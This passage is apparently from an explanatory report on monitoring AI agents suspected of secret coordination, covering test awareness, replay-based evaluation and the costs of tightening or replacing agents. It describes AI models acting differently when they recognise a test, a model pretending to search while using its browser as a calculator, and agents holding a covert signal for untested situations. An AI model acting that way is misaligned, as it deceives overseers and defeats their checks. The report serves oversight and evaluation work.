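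An agent that suspects a scenario is staged can also look worse than it is. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) notes that a model may behave well because it recognises an alignment test, but may also misbehave because it thinks its surroundings are simulated and its actions have no consequences. Most of the models in that investigation considered whether internet services such as GitHub were simulated in most samples. An alarm from a staged scenario therefore needs to be confirmed with evidence from real work, just as a clean result does.

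Replays of real work are harder to recognise as tests. Williams and colleagues took real conversations up to a user's message and let the model write the next reply. On three measures of test awareness, the rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. Tool use is harder to replay, because the agent may ask for something it didn't ask for originally, and another model then has to invent the answer. In coding tasks, a judge mistook the simulated version for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator had the original conversation, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only access to network services. The purchasing firm could give its simulator the warehouse timetable from the week in question.

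A realistic replay can still miss rare or new behaviour. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator while pretending to search in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2. They also note that a failure that happens once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. The more serious problem for the firm is that a replay would miss a signal the agents have reserved for a situation that has not yet occurred, because no log contains a prompt that would trigger it.

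### Choosing what to do

After an alarm or a long clean record, the firm can accept the remaining risk, restrict the agent to a tighter format or replace it. Suppose a coordinating agent costs the firm $200,000 a year. A tighter format prevents 80% of the damage and costs $15,000 in lost flexibility. Replacing the agent prevents all the damage and costs $40,000, mainly because the new one has to learn about the suppliers. The table gives the expected cost of each choice.

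| Result | Probability of a tie | Accept the risk | Tighten the format | Replace the agent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No alarm, prior 5% | 2.8% | $6,000 | $16,000 | $40,000 |
| Alarm, prior 1% | 31% | $62,000 | $27,000 | $40,000 |
| Alarm, prior 5% | 70% | $140,000 | $43,000 | $40,000 |

With these invented costs, accepting the risk is cheapest when the probability of secret communication is below about 9%, and replacing the agent is cheapest when it is above about 63%. At 70%, replacement is only slightly cheaper than the next option, and if the real false-alarm rate is 4%, the probability drops to 37% and that advantage disappears. The firm can also undo a tighter format if later tests are clean, so tightening the format first and testing again is usually the better response to a single alarm.

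If firms replace agents that have a 70% probability of secret communication, three in ten of the replaced agents would be honest. A firm that replaces an honest agent loses what the agent knew about suppliers and gets no protection. If the firm also accuses the other five of collusion, it may damage its relations with companies whose warehouse it still shares.

The probe's threshold should also depend on these consequences. Gao suggests choosing the threshold with the highest benefit from real alarms after subtracting the harm from false alarms and the cost of monitoring. With a prior of 5%, the looser threshold in the first probability table is better unless wrongly condemning an honest agent does more than about 1.2 times the harm that catching a coordinating one prevents. With a prior of 1%, the stricter threshold is better unless a catch prevents more than four times the harm that a wrongful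 condemnation does.

A long clean record can justify giving the agent more freedom, but it is evidence only about the conditions the agent worked under. If the agent spent the year choosing among 16 standard texts, the firm has learned little about what the agent would do if it could write freely. The firm should loosen one restriction at a time and restart the count for the 3/n limit after each change.
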